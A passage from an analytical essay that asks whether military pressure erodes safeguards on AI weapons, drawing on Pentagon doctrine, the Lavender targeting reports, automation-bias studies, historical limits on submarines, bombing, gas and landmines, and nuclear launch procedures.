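This is a forecast, and the document accompanies it with cautions. The Straits Times quotes passages that tell the military to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and that hold commanders responsible for following the laws of war whatever tool they use. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine also states that AI-assisted decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but provides none.

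In the Bloomberg report that NDTV republished, the Joint Staff said the revision came out of a process that lasted several years and drew on exercises and wargames. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the change as a reaction to the war with Iran. The Joint Staff also listed a stronger focus on reducing civilian harm as one of the main changes. On the day the story appeared, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to support commanders. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision".

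The case shows more about how easily a military can rewrite its rules than about why it does so. No legislature voted on the revision, and the most recent public version dates from 2018. If the military turned the forecast into an instruction in the next edition, the public might again find out from a journalist.

### Rules without enough people to enforce them

A rule can also lose its effect because nobody has the time or authority to apply it. In the GAO study of October 2026, officials on some of the 10 AI projects reported requirements that did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, or could not say whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Six of the 10 had identified risks in operational use. But according to EconoTimes, the study also found that seven officials expected continuous monitoring, all 10 organisations had taken at least one step towards the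 tenet on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

Staffing was worse than these answers suggest. The division that promotes the tenets had three people and seven empty posts, which officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill during a reorganisation. The council in which the services compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four organisations said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had in those months. The council still has no charter to set how often it must meet. In April 2026, according to Military Times, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 lines of effort in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. Reviewers of autonomous weapons must consult this plan.

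Military pressure does not explain all of what GAO found, much of which looks like ordinary neglect of a low-profile office. The council stopped meeting under the previous administration, and officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. GAO put its questions to the 10 projects between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth's strategy and the war with Iran.

Pressure may explain why the gaps persist. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth argued that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment". A department that believes this has little reason to rush to hire people whose job includes slowing projects down. The Pentagon did accept both of GAO's recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to deal with the division's staffing. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but GAO's report was then only eight days old.

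Testing has a similar problem. Directive 3000.09 makes the department's operational testing office responsible for judging whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the standards. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The testing rule would not change, but the office would have far fewer people to apply it.

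Bureaucratic incentives can push in the same direction. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, Hegseth's September order on counter-drone weapons requires any official who rejects a request to send a signed explanation to a central task force. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the applicant must notify the secretary's office. Approving a request apparently requires no such explanation. This is probably a sensible way to reduce delays for a net-firing interceptor. But if the same rules applied to weapons that attack people, reviewers would learn that only refusals get them into trouble.

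### Twenty seconds for each target

Human approval can stop working as a safeguard even when a person still approves every target. The best-documented example is Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, Lavender scored residents of Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and at one point it had marked about 37,000 people. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found the system was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then approved it for wide use and no longer required officers to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer, who described himself as a "stamp of approval", said he spent about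 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour. If Lavender is wrong about 10 percent of them, 18 are mistakes. Checking that each target is male would catch any women among the 18, but not policemen, militants' brothers or men who share a militant's name. Lavender reportedly misidentified men from all three groups as fighters.

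A shortage of reviewers does not convincingly explain such short checks. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At five minutes each, the checks would have taken 3,083 hours, or less than eight weeks for a team of ten working 40-hour weeks. The officer also said he handled dozens of targets a day, and checking sixty at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. He presumably had other work, but it seems more likely that his superiors wanted little checking than that he had no time for it.

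The same officers said the army had loosened its limits on civilian deaths. In the first weeks of the war, it allowed strikes on a junior militant that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and in some cases strikes on a senior commander that were expected to kill more than 100. Earlier rules had allowed no civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the attack, and maintained that its forces followed the law.

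The Israeli army denies much of the account of Lavender. It stated in 2024 that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal conditions for an attack. The review times and the error rate come from anonymous officers, and the army has published no records that would confirm or refute them. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because an army can require an independent check and still have officers who spend only 20 seconds on it.

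The change to the casualty limit in Gaza is a clear case of a state under attack loosening a restraint, and it took less than a day. The military only had to change a number in an order, so this could have happened without AI. The 20-second review depended on the software, because staff working by hand could not have produced 37,000 names for approval so quickly.

### Why people accept the machine's answer

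Even a reviewer with plenty of time may defer to the machine. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and the political scientist Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. After answering, some participants saw a recommendation that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system. Participants could then change their answers.

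How far people followed the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it too readily, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. A short introductory course might therefore make operators worse reviewers, by giving them confidence in the system without teaching them much about when it fails. A division with three people would struggle to offer a longer course.

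The participants were ordinary members of the public making judgements with no consequences. Trained officers may be more sceptical, or less so if their training rewards speed. In 2003 the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to decide, and accepted the computer's mistaken classification.

In another pair of experiments, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had people decide whether to fire on targets they had seen only briefly on a screen. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Most people changed their answer when the robot disagreed, and overall accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing. The robot's advice was useless by design, but deferring to a system that is right nine times in ten would usually improve a weak reviewer's score, which makes the habit of deferring hard to break.

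But deference also means that the human reviewer is no longer an independent check on the machine. Suppose a machine is wrong about 100 of 1,000 targets and the reviewer overrules a third of those mistakes. About 67 mistaken strikes still go ahead with human approval. More time for review helps only if the reviewer also has information that the machine did not supply, such as a new image or a call to someone who knows the street.

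A military has some reason to want better reviews, since a strike on the wrong house wastes a bomb and leaves the real target alive. That reason is weakest when bombs are cheap and commanders want more targets. According to The Straits Times, some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help, such as a program that compares each target with public maps and flags anything odd for a person to check. This would add a safeguard with almost no delay.

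### The school in Minab

Those experts were speaking after a strike early in the 2026 war with Iran hit an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. NOTUS describes the strike as a mistaken American attack on a school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

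The strike has become a common example of the dangers of military AI because American forces used AI models, including Claude, to help find targets in that war. Neither NOTUS nor The Straits Times reports that investigators found that AI selected the school, or that a person approved the strike because of an AI recommendation. An old database entry can mislead a human planner just as easily. Until investigators publish a finding on AI's role, the strike is not evidence for or against AI safeguards.

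### Would a law hold better?

Congress could prevent the Pentagon from changing some of these rules on its own. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The bill would also require that people be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, that the weapon record how it selected its targets, and that the department log failures and near misses in a central repository. A separate clause would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

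The bill is not meant to stop the use of autonomous weapons. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association, and the Republican majority accepted language that came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS notes, does not specify what that judgement would involve. A weapon with a human on the loop could therefore comply.

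The bill would mainly make removing safeguards slower and more visible. A secretary who wanted to abolish the review would have to persuade Congress to amend a statute, whereas today he can reissue a directive. Target records would also give investigators something to examine if officers began approving names every 20 seconds, provided the law covered decision support as well as weapons. But the bill relies on the testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut, so the law could be enforced as weakly as the directive. Horowitz, who is relaxed about the update to the directive, told NOTUS that a law making humans central to decisions on force is a place where Congress "could make a difference".

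The provisions were not yet law in early December 2026. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* indicates that lawmakers were still arguing over the defence bill after 3 December, including over a new military command for autonomous warfare. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses and its supporters will have to start again in a new Congress, where Reed is in line to chair the committee.

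## How earlier wartime restraints fared

A statute would slow the Pentagon down in peacetime, but a war can put far more pressure on a rule than a budget dispute can. The argument's fourth premise is that once a state wants to remove a safeguard, nothing stronger holds it back, such as law, fear of accidents or resistance from officers. Autonomous weapons are too new to test this premise well. Older weapons are more useful because states had agreed to limit several of them before a major war began.

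### Submarines and merchant ships

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 prohibited submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first making sure the people on board were safe. The major powers, including Germany, reaffirmed the rule in 1936. Diplomats had borrowed it from the law for surface warships, which could stop a ship, search it and take its crew aboard. A submarine had no room for another crew, and a merchant ship could ram or shell it once it surfaced to give a warning.

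This problem had already appeared in the First World War. German submarines followed the rules at first, but Britain armed its merchant ships, and in February 1915 Germany announced that it would sink ships around the British Isles without warning. American protests over the sinking of the liner Lusitania, which killed more than 1,000 people, persuaded Germany to hold back, on and off, until January 1917. According to Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, the later treaties repeated the rule without making it any easier to obey.

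On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his navy to follow the rule. That evening a German submarine torpedoed the British liner Athenia, killing 112 people. Its captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser. Britain called the attack deliberate and took countermeasures, which German submariners cited as a reason to relax the rule. Germany added exceptions for ships that sailed without lights or used their radios when stopped. By October it was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction, so the rule had lasted about a month. Britain abandoned it in the spring of 1940. The US Navy did not try to follow it. Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, it ordered its fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare".

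Some German officers wanted to keep the submarine rule in name only. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) describes a naval staff paper of 22 September 1939 that suggested silently permitting attacks on darkened ships if captains recorded that they had mistaken them for warships. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, later testified that the navy never issued such an order. The Nuremberg judges did not base his sentence on breaches of the rule, partly because Britain and the United States had fought in the same way.

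Legro doubts that the submarine's weaknesses explain everything, because British crews behaved differently. In December 1939 the British submarine Salmon found the German liner Bremen 2,000 yards away. It surfaced and ordered the ship to stop, as the rule required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. The captain reported that the navy had specifically stressed the law to submarine commanders. Legro attributes the difference to military culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the right way to fight. German submariners had trained to attack trade, while the Royal Navy favoured battleships and thought little of submarines. The American order doesn't fit this explanation well, since by Legro's own account the US Navy had also neglected the submarine between the wars. Japan's dependence on shipping apparently mattered more than military culture in that case.

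### Bombing cities

The 1907 Hague rules forbade attacks on undefended towns. When war broke out in September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked governments to pledge not to bomb civilians as long as their enemies held back too. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended. Poland could do little in return and managed only one air raid on Germany.

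Britain and Germany were more careful with each other. But in May 1940, the Royal Air Force began bombing industrial targets in German cities, so inaccurately that many bombs fell on nearby homes. Scharre and Lamberth present this as a response to the German bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,000 people, though newspapers reported 30,000. Legro, however, dates the first British raid, which was possibly accidental, to the night of 11 May, three days before Rotterdam. Germany did not retaliate in kind, and Hitler reportedly assumed that someone on the British side had acted rashly.

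On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot oil refineries and aircraft factories east of London and hit the capital by mistake, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day and sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. In September Germany began the mass bombing of London. The two countries had refrained from bombing each other's capitals for just under a year, and their restraint over other cities had ended sooner.

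Fear of retaliation had helped sustain this restraint, but it also helped end it, because each side had promised to hold back only while the other did. Scharre and Lamberth think the rule's main defect was that it allowed attacks on military targets inside cities, so nobody could tell an error from a decision to escalate. Legro thinks Churchill may have known that the London raid was an accident. Churchill had already asked about bombing Berlin in July and given 1 September as a planning date. The RAF had spent two decades preparing to win wars by breaking civilian morale, so strategic bombing was the option it had ready for him. The German air force had trained mostly to support the army, and Legro thinks this is why Germany did not respond to the British raids in May.

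### Poison gas

The first ban on gas failed. An 1899 declaration prohibited projectiles that spread poison gas, but France tried tear gas grenades within weeks of the start of the First World War. In April 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine near Ypres, arguing that the ban did not cover gas from canisters. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed that loophole by banning any use of gas in war, though many states reserved the right to retaliate with gas.

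In the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. None of them made significant use of gas on the European battlefields, even when losing. This restraint did not extend to people who had no gas of their own. Japan used gas against China, and Germany murdered people with it in the Holocaust.

Those exceptions support the usual explanation, fear of retaliation. But the same fear did not prevent escalation in the air war. Several incidents could have set off a gas war but did not. Polish mustard gas killed German soldiers at a bridge in 1939, and the German command decided that Poland's leaders had not ordered it. In the summer of 1941, twelve German soldiers in the Soviet Union had mustard gas wounds, and the army dismissed most of the reports for lack of evidence. In December 1943, in the Italian port of Bari,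 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. About 1,000 civilians died, many from the gas, and the Allies tried to cover it up. In the air war, by contrast, an accidental bombing of London that killed four people had led to the bombing of Berlin.

By April 1945 Germany had little left to lose, so the threat of retaliation should have deterred it least. Even then, its army moved gas stocks away from the front to avoid giving the Allies a pretext for using theirs. Legro cites a historian who suggests that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end of the war and that his officers did not carry them out. If so, their refusal would be a striking example of the resistance that the fourth premise rules out, but the evidence is uncertain.

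The limited usefulness of gas explains much of the restraint on its use in the Second World War. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, roughly half of 1 percent of the dead, and rarely killed troops who had protective equipment. It still had some military value, because soldiers in gas masks see, breathe and shoot badly, and British officers who tested it in 1939 called it "a potential weapon of great value". But neither side expected gas to win the war. German generals relied on fast advances that gas would have slowed, and the RAF did not want to carry gas instead of explosives and firebombs.

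Lack of preparation is a weaker explanation because the stockpiles were large. Legro shows that the British army neglected gas, but this was largely because officers disliked it. A government that wanted to use gas could have prepared during more than five years of war.

Moral aversion did not stop the same governments from burning cities, or Britain from planning to use gas if Germany invaded. Allied troops used flamethrowers to kill Japanese soldiers in caves, while some people thought it would be illegitimate to use gas for the same purpose. Aversion may have mattered mainly because it set gas apart from other weapons, which gave both sides an obvious place to stop. Most plausibly, they refrained from using gas because it offered too little to justify the enemy's retaliation, and because a simple rule let each side see that the other was still holding back.

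### Landmines and cluster munitions

The most recent case involves countries that are at peace but have a neighbour at war. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It took effect in 1999, and no member left for more than 26 years. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then completed their withdrawal in December 2025 (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Finland followed in January 2026. Poland left on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

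All five cited the threat from Russia. In a joint statement reported in TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*, the Polish and Baltic defence ministers said that military threats had "significantly increased". The speaker of Lithuania's parliament said that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions".

Lithuania had already left the treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025, according to Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that helps people injured by such weapons. Ukrinform's *Lithuania pulls from convention banning cluster munitions* reports that the defence minister told parliament that a country preparing its defence should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold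 ban treaty* (2025) reports that at least 47 countries condemned the decision.

Most members of the cluster munitions and mine ban treaties have stayed in them. More than 110 states remained bound by the cluster munitions ban after Lithuania left, according to the Red Cross (ICRC) statement *Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL*. About 162 belong to the mine ban, including Lebanon, which joined in 2026 during a conflict, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. But countries such as Portugal and Peru give up very little by staying in. Six NATO members have a land border with Russia, and Norway is the only one still in either treaty. Norway's foreign minister said states must keep their obligations even though Russia's war has changed European security, according to Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania withdraws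 from Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Norway's border with Russia is also short and far to the north, so mines may be less useful to it.

Unlike the powers that broke the submarine rule, these governments left lawfully, with six months' notice. States have a reason to leave the mine ban before a war starts, because a country at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine, already at war, remains a party but says it has "suspended" the treaty, a step Landmine Monitor (2025) calls unlawful. It now produces mines, some 3D-printed, and drops them from drones.

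A state that leaves the landmine treaty does not have to use mines, and Estonia said in March 2025 that it had no plans to do so. In October 2026 its parliament lifted a ban on transporting mines through the country, according to Ukrinform. Overton (2026) reports in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* that Finland plans to acquire a million mines. Poland is also preparing to restock.

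Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that many countries may have felt after the Cold War that they were giving up weapons they did not use anyway. If so, two decades of compliance were little evidence of how the ban would fare once a member expected an invasion.

### What makes a restraint last

Scharre and Lamberth compared several dozen attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to nuclear treaties. They considered a weapon's low military value the most important factor in making a restraint last. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the rich in 1523 but reversed this when he went to war with France 20 years later. Japan, which had no serious foreign enemy, gave up guns almost entirely for 250 years.

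Their other conditions are a clear line, violations that the enemy can see, a credible threat of retaliation, and a rule that armed forces can obey in practice. Whether the rule is legally binding seems to make little difference. The idea of a clear line comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking to each other. "Some gas" would raise questions about how much, where and against whom.

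The table below gives a rough judgement of how far each rule met four of these conditions.

| Rule | Low military value? | Clear line? | Visible violations? | Credible retaliation? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines must protect merchant crews | No | No | Yes, but the circumstances were disputable | Partly | Germany kept it for about a month, the United States for hours |
| No bombing of civilians | Air forces disagreed | No | Yes, but not whether they were deliberate | Yes, between Britain and Germany | Collapsed within a year |
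| No poison gas | Fairly low | Yes | Mostly | Yes, between the major powers | Held on the European battlefields |
| No anti-personnel mines | No, for a state that fears invasion | Yes | Mostly | No, since Russia never joined and already uses them | Five of Russia's neighbours left |

These four cases are thin evidence because four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and the cases cover at most four of them. Gas met every condition, so we cannot tell from that case which one mattered most. Scholars also choose the cases and know how each one ended, so they may be tempted to call a line clear because the rule held.

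Legro's work also relies on a small sample, since he tested four theories on seven wartime episodes. His own theory predicted all seven outcomes correctly, while each rival predicted two or three, but this is less impressive because he already knew the outcomes. In *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (2014), he describes decisions on the use of force in war as "least likely" cases, where most scholars would expect culture to matter least. Choosing such cases is a sensible way to set a hard test, but the sample is still small. The older cases all involve physical weapons, and none involves a limit that an army can change by updating software.

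### Applying the conditions to AI weapons

Requiring human approval for each attack is similar to the submarine rule because both make the weapon easier to defeat. A submarine had to surface to obey the rule, which exposed it to attack, and a drone has to keep a radio link, which the enemy can jam. States are therefore most likely to abandon the approval requirement where links often fail, once the software can find and attack targets well without an operator.

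The software limits that protect an army's own forces will probably last longest. A cap of two attacks per flight is more likely to be removed, because a commander will resent it the first time it stops a drone from attacking a third target.

The rule "a person approves every attack" is less clear than "no gas" because it leaves questions of degree. An officer may spend 20 seconds on an approval, or approve a strike on a tank formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is even vaguer. Software limits can be exact, but 30 minutes is no more natural a stopping point than 40, so an army can extend the limit a little at a time.

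Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting physical features that outsiders can see, for example by banning all small armed drones, regardless of their software. Such a ban would be as clear as the ban on gas. But small drones are now among the main weapons of both armies in Ukraine, so the ban would require those armies to give up far too much.

Soldiers can usually tell when the enemy has used gas, but not whether a human approved an attack. Leaders may find it hard to know even whether their own forces require that approval. They could keep gas in depots under central control, but crews near the front often control a drone's settings. Leaders could more easily restrict a fully autonomous mode if it worked only with a code from headquarters.

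Retaliation is a poor deterrent when nobody can see the violation. If a faulty drone killed 50 people in a border town, their government could easily mistake the fault for a new policy, much as a navigation error in 1940 led to the bombing of Berlin. Retaliation with drones is also a milder threat than retaliation with gas, because an enemy that stops requiring human approval in return mainly adds faster, less reliable drones to a war that already has many. The threat also doesn't protect people whose own side has few drones, just as it didn't protect Warsaw in 1939.

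Under Legro's theory, officers' preferences may also be a source of restraint. British and German officers disliked gas partly because it complicated their operations and brought civilian chemists into military affairs. Many commanders may also dislike weapons that choose their own targets, because these can kill the commanders' own troops and leave them to answer for the deaths. In 2003 American commanders restricted the Patriot's automatic mode, though no treaty required it. But officers can also dislike a safeguard, as some American officers disliked locks on nuclear weapons, and their preferences may change as they train with new weapons. A service that spends ten years building drone swarms that need no approval to attack could end up recommending their use, as the RAF in 1940 recommended the kind of attack it had prepared for.

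## How a nuclear launch is ordered and what is already automated

Nuclear weapons can destroy a country within an hour, and the person deciding whether to launch them may have only minutes. No state is publicly known to let a machine launch them by itself, but machines do much of the work before and after the decision.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment that a state uses to warn of an attack and to decide on, order and carry out a nuclear strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) estimates that the American version has about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon is replacing many of them.

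### The American launch sequence

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, became a well-informed critic of these arrangements. The table follows his timetable in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), which assumes a Russian attack with land-based missiles.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and alert command centres | Automated |
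| 1–4 | Warning teams rate their confidence that an attack is under way | People, with decision support |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect advisers by phone or video | People |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options | People, with decision support |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles, and computers update the likely targets | Automated, with people confirming the attack |
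| 10–17 | The president decides | Only a person |
| 17–18 | The president names an option and proves his identity with a code | Only a person |
| 18–20 | A Pentagon command centre writes and sends the order | People, over automated links |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order's codes, then target, unlock and launch the missiles | People, using launch computers |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Automated |
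| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States | |

The satellites and radars detect different physical signals, so a fault in one kind of sensor should not appear in the other, but false reports are still unavoidable. Strategic Command's 2011 rules for missile warning require nearly error-free reports of attacks on North America (Hayes 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*). For shorter-range missiles fired at troops abroad, the rules allow more false reports so that warnings arrive faster.

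Operators of that second system must take two separate actions to release a warning in peacetime, but in a crisis or war the site commander may let them release it with a single action. The military thus decided in advance that commanders could waive a small safeguard under pressure. That safeguard protects against mistaken warnings to troops, not a mistaken nuclear launch.

Only the president can order a launch, and no law requires him to consult anyone first. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the briefcase that a military aide carries near the president. It holds a decision aid on paper, a book of prepared strike options that lawyers have already reviewed. A former aide compared it to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president also has a card with a code that proves who he is but does not unlock any weapon. The unlocking codes go to the crews in the launch order, a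 message of about 150 characters.

Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after their crews receive the order, and submarines need about 15 minutes. Five crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two of them can launch the whole squadron, so a few refusals would not stop an attack. Nobody can recall a missile in flight. People make mistakes at this stage too. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command accidentally sent a practice launch order as a real one.

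In Blair's timetable, the president has seven minutes to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, estimates two or three minutes at best. The time could be shorter in an attack from submarines near the coast, whose missiles can arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. In Blair's timetable, about five minutes pass between the president's order and the first American launch, so to launch before those missiles arrive, the president would have to decide by minute 10, just as the briefing ends.

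These deadlines don't apply if the president proposes a strike when no missiles are incoming. Advisers then have time to object, though he can still overrule them.

### Launch on warning

The time pressure on a president comes from launch on warning, the option to fire missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Silos cannot move, so an enemy can target them and destroy any missiles still inside. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, so a president could wait for proof of an attack, lose many of the land-based missiles and still retaliate from submarines.

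The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, traces how the option of launching missiles on warning of an attack developed. New infrared satellites made it more practical in the early 1970s, and it entered American war plans later in the decade. Harold Brown, later defense secretary, argued in 1970 that it would make a Soviet attack on American silos risky and unattractive. William Odom, a White House military adviser, objected in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". Another official, Paul Nitze, thought launching on warning during an intense crisis would be "inexcusably dangerous".

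Ronald Reagan's policy was to leave Soviet planners unsure whether he would launch on warning, without depending on that option. As a candidate, George W. Bush criticised the high alert, and Barack Obama wanted to reduce the role of rapid launch, but neither ended it. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch on warning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

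The shortage of time is therefore partly a choice. A government that thinks seven minutes is too short for a human decision could plan to absorb the first strike and retaliate later, instead of automating the decision to make it faster. That plan would probably mean losing many land-based missiles, and perhaps some deterrence.

### Launch authority given in advance

In the 1950s American presidents dealt with the shortage of time by letting certain commanders use nuclear weapons without asking first. Warning systems barely existed, and the president could not reliably reach his forces. In April 1956 Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defence units to fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved broader instructions that let some commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach him or had no time to try.

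Advisers to Eisenhower's successors worried even more than he had about giving officers too much freedom. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president.

Another set of standing orders, code-named Furtherance, called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. "Automatic" meant that officers, not a machine, would launch the weapons without needing a further decision. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with Lyndon Johnson urged him to revise the orders. He did, and among other changes he told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons only.

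Later governments withdrew the remaining authority, apparently the last of it in 1992. Submarine crews could still physically launch without an outside code until 1997. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

The United States began tightening human control over its nuclear weapons in the middle of the Cold War, which counts against the prediction that rivalry leads states to remove safeguards. But better communications and earlier warning had also made central control less of a military disadvantage, so the case is weak evidence of what a state would do if keeping control remained a serious handicap.

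### Russia and China

Outsiders know much less about Russia's arrangements. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase connected to the command system, but analysts disagree about whether the president needs another official's agreement. Western specialists believe the General Staff can launch missiles directly from its command posts, without crews in the field. The National Security Archive considers remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 strong evidence that Russia plans to launch on warning.

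In China, the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, has the authority to order a launch. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed. That made a false alarm less dangerous, because China had few weapons it could fire quickly. It has since built hundreds of missile silos and put warning satellites into orbit. The Pentagon believes China is developing its own form of launch on warning, known as "early warning counterstrike".

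### Perimeter

Soviet leaders of the early 1980s feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Giving commanders advance authority to retaliate could have solved that problem. But Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the Soviet Union lacked both a clear line of succession and trust between civilian leaders and the military. It instead built a dead hand system, which lets nuclear retaliation go ahead if the leadership is dead or cut off.

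The system was called Perimeter, and it entered service in the mid-1980s. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who worked on it, later described the steps:

1. In a crisis, a senior leader switches the system on. In normal times it cannot lead to a launch.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground shocks, radiation and sudden changes in air pressure.
3. If they find such signs, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, it assumes that somebody is alive to give orders.
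4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decide to act, they launch special rockets that fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles below.

Perimeter automated the checks and the transfer of authority but left the final step to a human crew. It is uncertain how much protection the crew provided. They could have refused to launch, but they would have had little information to base a refusal on beyond the sensor readings and the silent communication lines. The Patriot crew in 2003 had similarly little independent information.

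Accounts also differ on whether a fully automatic version existed. In interviews after the Cold War, one retired Soviet general described a system that could fire the command rockets without a crew. A weapons designer said he had worked on such a version but that the military leadership rejected it. The journalist David Hoffman also concludes in *The Dead Hand* that Soviet leaders considered full automation and decided to keep people in the bunker. That account is better supported, but Russia has not released the documents that could settle the matter.

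Perimeter's current condition is just as unclear. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that the system still existed and was on duty. Former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "dead hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump in 2025. Both men had reasons to want foreigners to believe in it, and nobody outside Russia has been able to check whether it works or how much of it is automatic.

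### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and at other command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board. Officers then found that the radar sites had detected no attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The satellites did not confirm one either. The alarm lasted six minutes according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and eight according to the National Security Archive.

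The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false alarm to software that simulated an attack for a test and had somehow reached the live warning display. It calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

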